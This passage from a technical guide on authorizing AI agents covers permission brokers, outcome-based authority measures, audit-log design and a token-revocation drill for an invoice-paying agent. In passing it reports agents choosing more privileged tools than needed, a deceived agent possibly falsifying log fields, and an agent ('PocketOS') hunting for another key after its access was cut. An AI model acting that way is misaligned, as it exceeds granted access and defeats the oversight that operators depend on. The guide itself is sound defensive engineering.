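LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three software kits for building agents, met none of the eight by default. The evidence is uneven because Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. None of the three kits is presented as an authorization system, so the finding is mainly a warning that developers have to add one.

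Following a specification doesn't guarantee a working control. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication. All 119 of the OAuth servers tested in the study had at least one authentication flaw.

Their own broker withstood 11 direct attacks, including attempts to widen a token's permissions, use an expired token and use a token derived from a revoked one. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. The company's plan could include one of these tests, in which someone copies a payment token to another machine and tries to use it without the agent's key.

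### The authority an agent has, needs and uses

Individual tests can miss a route that nobody thought of. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, start from outcomes instead. They list the results that matter and ask, for each one, which participants could bring it about by any route. This gives two main measures:

```text
System authority     = achievable outcomes / all listed outcomes
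Authority separation = average, over the achievable outcomes,
                       of the fewest participants who must act together
```

For the invoice agent, a short list might look like this:

| Outcome | With one service account | With the broker and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's record | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| Draft a payment | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| Release €1,840 | Agent alone | Agent and approver |
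| Email a supplier | Agent alone | Agent and approver |
| Change bank details | Agent alone | Not achievable |
| **System authority** | 5/5 = 1.0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| **Authority separation** | 5/5 = 1.0 | (1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.5 |

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, using a list of 599 outcomes. The name of a setting was often a poor guide to what it changed. Codex could achieve all 599 outcomes in "Full Access" mode and 597 in the modes that ask for approval, but it could achieve all of them alone in Full Access, compared with 53% in the other modes. OpenCode's planning mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the agent could still run shell commands, so it could achieve the same 537 outcomes as in building mode.

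The measures in AuthorityLens treat every outcome as equally important, so reading a record counts as much as redirecting a payment. They also count an approver who never reads the requests the same as a careful one. They cover what a configuration makes possible, but not what a task needs or how often the agent uses its permissions.

Other research suggests that programs are permitted to do much more than they actually do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. A log of the access an agent used can therefore include more than it needed. The log can also miss access the agent needs for handling disputed invoices,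 if there were none in the month under review.

Dangerous permissions that the agent has never used do not show up in its logs. *Ajar* (2026) looks for them in five defences, including Progent, by testing whether each one would allow calls that the agent did not make in its normal run. The company can do the same by submitting every operation in its tool classification to the broker, with several suppliers and amounts, and comparing the broker's decisions with the intended policy.

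### What an audit record must contain

After a disputed payment, an investigator needs to know who asked for it, which agent acted, what the task was, who approved it and what happened. OpenAI's minimum list covers all of these, along with the policy that applied and the decision each control made. For draft 5520, the combined record might be:

```json
{
  "task": "clerk-27/invoice-4471",
  "user": "clerk-27",
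  "agent": "spiffe://corp.example/agent/accounts-payable",
  "documents_read": ["invoice-4471", "order-2093"],
  "token": "release-7f3a",
  "action": "release_payment",
  "target": "draft-5520",
  "amount": "1840.00 EUR",
  "account_ending": "3021",
  "approval": { "id": "approval-881", "by": "finance-04" },
  "decision": { "by": "broker", "policy": "payments-v12", "result": "allow" },
  "result": { "by": "finance-system", "status": "paid", "payment": "90217" }
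}
```

Each part of a log entry should come from the component responsible for it. The user and agent come from the verified token, the approval from the approval service and the result from the finance system. If the agent supplied these fields, a deceived agent could supply false ones. In Alhindi's payment team, the kernel attaches a number identifying the caller to every call, so the log records the right caller even if an agent claims to be another. Every component has to log the task identifier, or nobody can join the entries reliably.

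The list of documents shows which texts could have influenced the agent, but not which one did. OpenAI recommends keeping references in the log instead of copies of sensitive content. A fingerprint of each document would also show whether someone later edited the invoice.

The log should include refusals as well, so that investigators can distinguish a blocked attempt from a completed payment.

Kodathala's gateway protects its log with a hash chain. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole database can also rebuild the chain, so the company should regularly store the latest fingerprint outside the database.

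The company can test its records by tracing a payment in the ledger back to the clerk's request and tracing an approval forward to the result.

### A revocation drill

The test plan checks that a removed clerk cannot get a new payment token. It does not show how long the tokens already issued continue to work. A drill can measure this on the copy of the finance system:

1. Prepare several hundred small payments to the test supplier, each with its own draft and approval.
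2. Issue the payment tokens just before the drill, so that they don't expire before anyone revokes them.
3. Start releasing one payment a second through each route that the agent or its servers can use. Have a second clerk's agent do the same as a control.
4. Disable the first clerk's access and record the time.
5. Keep sending requests until every token would have expired anyway. Don't stop at the first refusal, because another server with an older copy of the revocation list may accept the next request.
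6. For each route, find the last payment that the finance system committed after the revocation, and calculate the delay.

The result is the longest delay on any route between the revocation and the last successful payment, accurate to about a second. If the last payment went through 94 seconds after the revocation, an attacker would have had a minute and a half to keep making payments. The second clerk's payments should continue throughout. If they stop too, the refusals may come from an outage rather than the revocation. Every attempt needs its own token because the tokens are single-use, and reusing one would fail even if revocation didn't work.

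The company should predict the delay before it starts:

| Route | Longest expected delay |
|---|---|
| A new token exchange | None |
| An existing payment token that the server checks with the token service | A few seconds |
| An existing payment token that the server checks only by itself | 2 minutes |
| A token that the MCP server obtains by exchanging the agent's token | 2 minutes, or almost 4 if the exchange ignores the clerk's status and the new token can outlast the old one |
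| A payment order waiting for the five o'clock bank run | Until the run, unless someone cancels it |

If the measured delay is longer than predicted, the likely cause is a cached decision or an unlisted route. The drill should also cover the nightly agent, because its mandate does not depend on any clerk's account.

Stopping the agent is a separate step from revoking its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. If an administrator only stops the agent's program, the MCP server may still finish the agent's last request, a thief can still use a copied token, and a scheduler may restart the agent. If the administrator only revokes the credentials, the agent keeps running and can still send out data it has already read, or look for another key, as the PocketOS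 agent did.

The company should therefore run the drill three times, first with only a stop, then with only a revocation, and then with both. After the third run, staff should cancel any payment orders still waiting and check every payment marked "unknown" with the bank. OpenAI recommends practising such responses, including to a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before giving agents broad autonomy.
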